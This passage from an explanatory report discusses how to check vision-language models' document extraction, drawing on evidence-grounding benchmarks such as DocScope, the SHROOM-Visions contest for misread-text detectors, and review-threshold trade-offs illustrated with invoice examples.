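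De Grandis and colleagues labelled the evidence automatically. Their software hides each element of the page in turn and calculates

Δ = log(perplexity with the element hidden) − log(perplexity of the full page).

Perplexity rises as the model gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities, so the element with the largest Δ is the one the answer depends on most. After the software removed unclear cases, its choice matched human annotators' in 98.9% of a DocVQA sample. The labels are therefore good but coarse. If the invoice's subtotal and total are in one table, the same box is correct for both, and a model that returned one amount instead of the other would still get a full score for location.

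Hiding parts of the page could also serve as a check. If software covered the printed total and the model still gave 1,284.50 the same probability, the model might have added up the other amounts instead of reading the total. This check would not catch a misreading such as R7K-47830-Q, because a misreading also depends on the printed number.

### A wrong answer with a convincing location

The opposite error is clearer in long documents. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts found there and the final answer. Thirteen people annotated the evidence for 1,124 questions on 273 documents averaging 51 pages. In the table, the region score counts only regions that fully cover the evidence, and the fact score is the share of extracted facts consistent with that evidence.

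| Model | Answers right | Page F1 | Region F1 | Facts consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 87.6 | 39.7 | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 86.0 | 42.9 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.8% | 68.7 | 22.7 | 48.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the best at finding regions, yet about two in five of its extracted facts disagreed with the evidence. The researchers examined nearly 200 errors by hand. In 76.5% of those where the page and region were largely right but the extracted fact was wrong, the model had misread a table, chart, text or other visual detail. On the invoice, such an error would put a box around R7K-41830-Q but give R7K-47830-Q as the answer. A clerk who only checks that the box surrounds an invoice number would approve the wrong value.

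A smaller box can make a wrong answer look better supported. When given only the relevant pages, stronger models stopped drawing large boxes and tried to pick out exact rows. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 boxed the wrong row of a table, and in another, GPT-5.4 drew its box several rows away from the correct row.

Feng and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 gave complete evidence for 29% of its correct answers, the highest share of any model tested. Gemini did so for 14%. These rates would be higher for a single invoice field, because a question had about four evidence regions on average and missing any one made the evidence incomplete. For 44% of Gemini's correct answers, the pages and facts were complete and only the boxes fell short.

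### Detectors of misread text

A separate model can also look for errors in a finished response. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 27 teams built such detectors. Each detector was given an image, a question and a response, and had to mark the false words and name the type of error. The table gives the teams' F1 scores for English responses.

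| Type of error | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count of visible items | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Misread text | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Visible thing described wrongly | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Invented thing or event | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Misread text came second in French, Italian and Chinese too, with best scores between 0.51 and 0.54. A detector that finds half of the misread passages, and whose warnings are false half the time, has an F1 of about 0.5. Such a detector could help a clerk decide what to check first but could not replace the clerk.

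These scores may not carry over to invoices. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, built the dataset from photographs, many showing strange objects or paired with misleading questions, and the responses are ordinary sentences. Invoice errors may be easier to catch because checking one extracted field is easier than finding a false phrase in a paragraph, or harder because small print is more difficult to check than a road sign. The annotators also disagreed about what counted as an error.

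Checking with a general-purpose model was also unreliable. Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to label the type of error, if any, in each response. Its label matched that of at least one of the three annotators for 66% of human-written responses, but for only 46% to 57% of VLM responses, depending on the VLM.

### How strict should the check be?

Any check that produces a score needs a threshold, and values that score below it go to a clerk. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 values and 50 are wrong. The figures in the table are made up, but the pattern is typical.

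| Accept if the score is at least | Sent to a clerk | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 14 | 36 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 29 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 250 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 46 | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 requires four more reviews for each additional error caught. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 requires 13, and the last step, above 0.95, requires about 63. If a missed error costs a business as much as 40 reviews, it should stop at 0.95.

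The same calculation can change which check is best. In the OCRBench v2 results, the probes flagged 248 fewer answers for review per 1,000 than repeated runs did, but missed 68 more errors per 1,000. Repeated runs are therefore the better choice, despite their much lower abstention accuracy, if missing one error is worse than doing about 3.6 extra reviews, as it almost certainly is when the error is a wrong bank account number.

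Raising the confidence threshold won't catch the errors with the highest confidence scores. If the model is confident of the wrong name "Halcyon Paints", the name may pass even a threshold of 0.99, while a search of an exact text layer would catch it. A business also needs clerks to check a random sample of the values that passed, so that it can estimate how many errors it missed.
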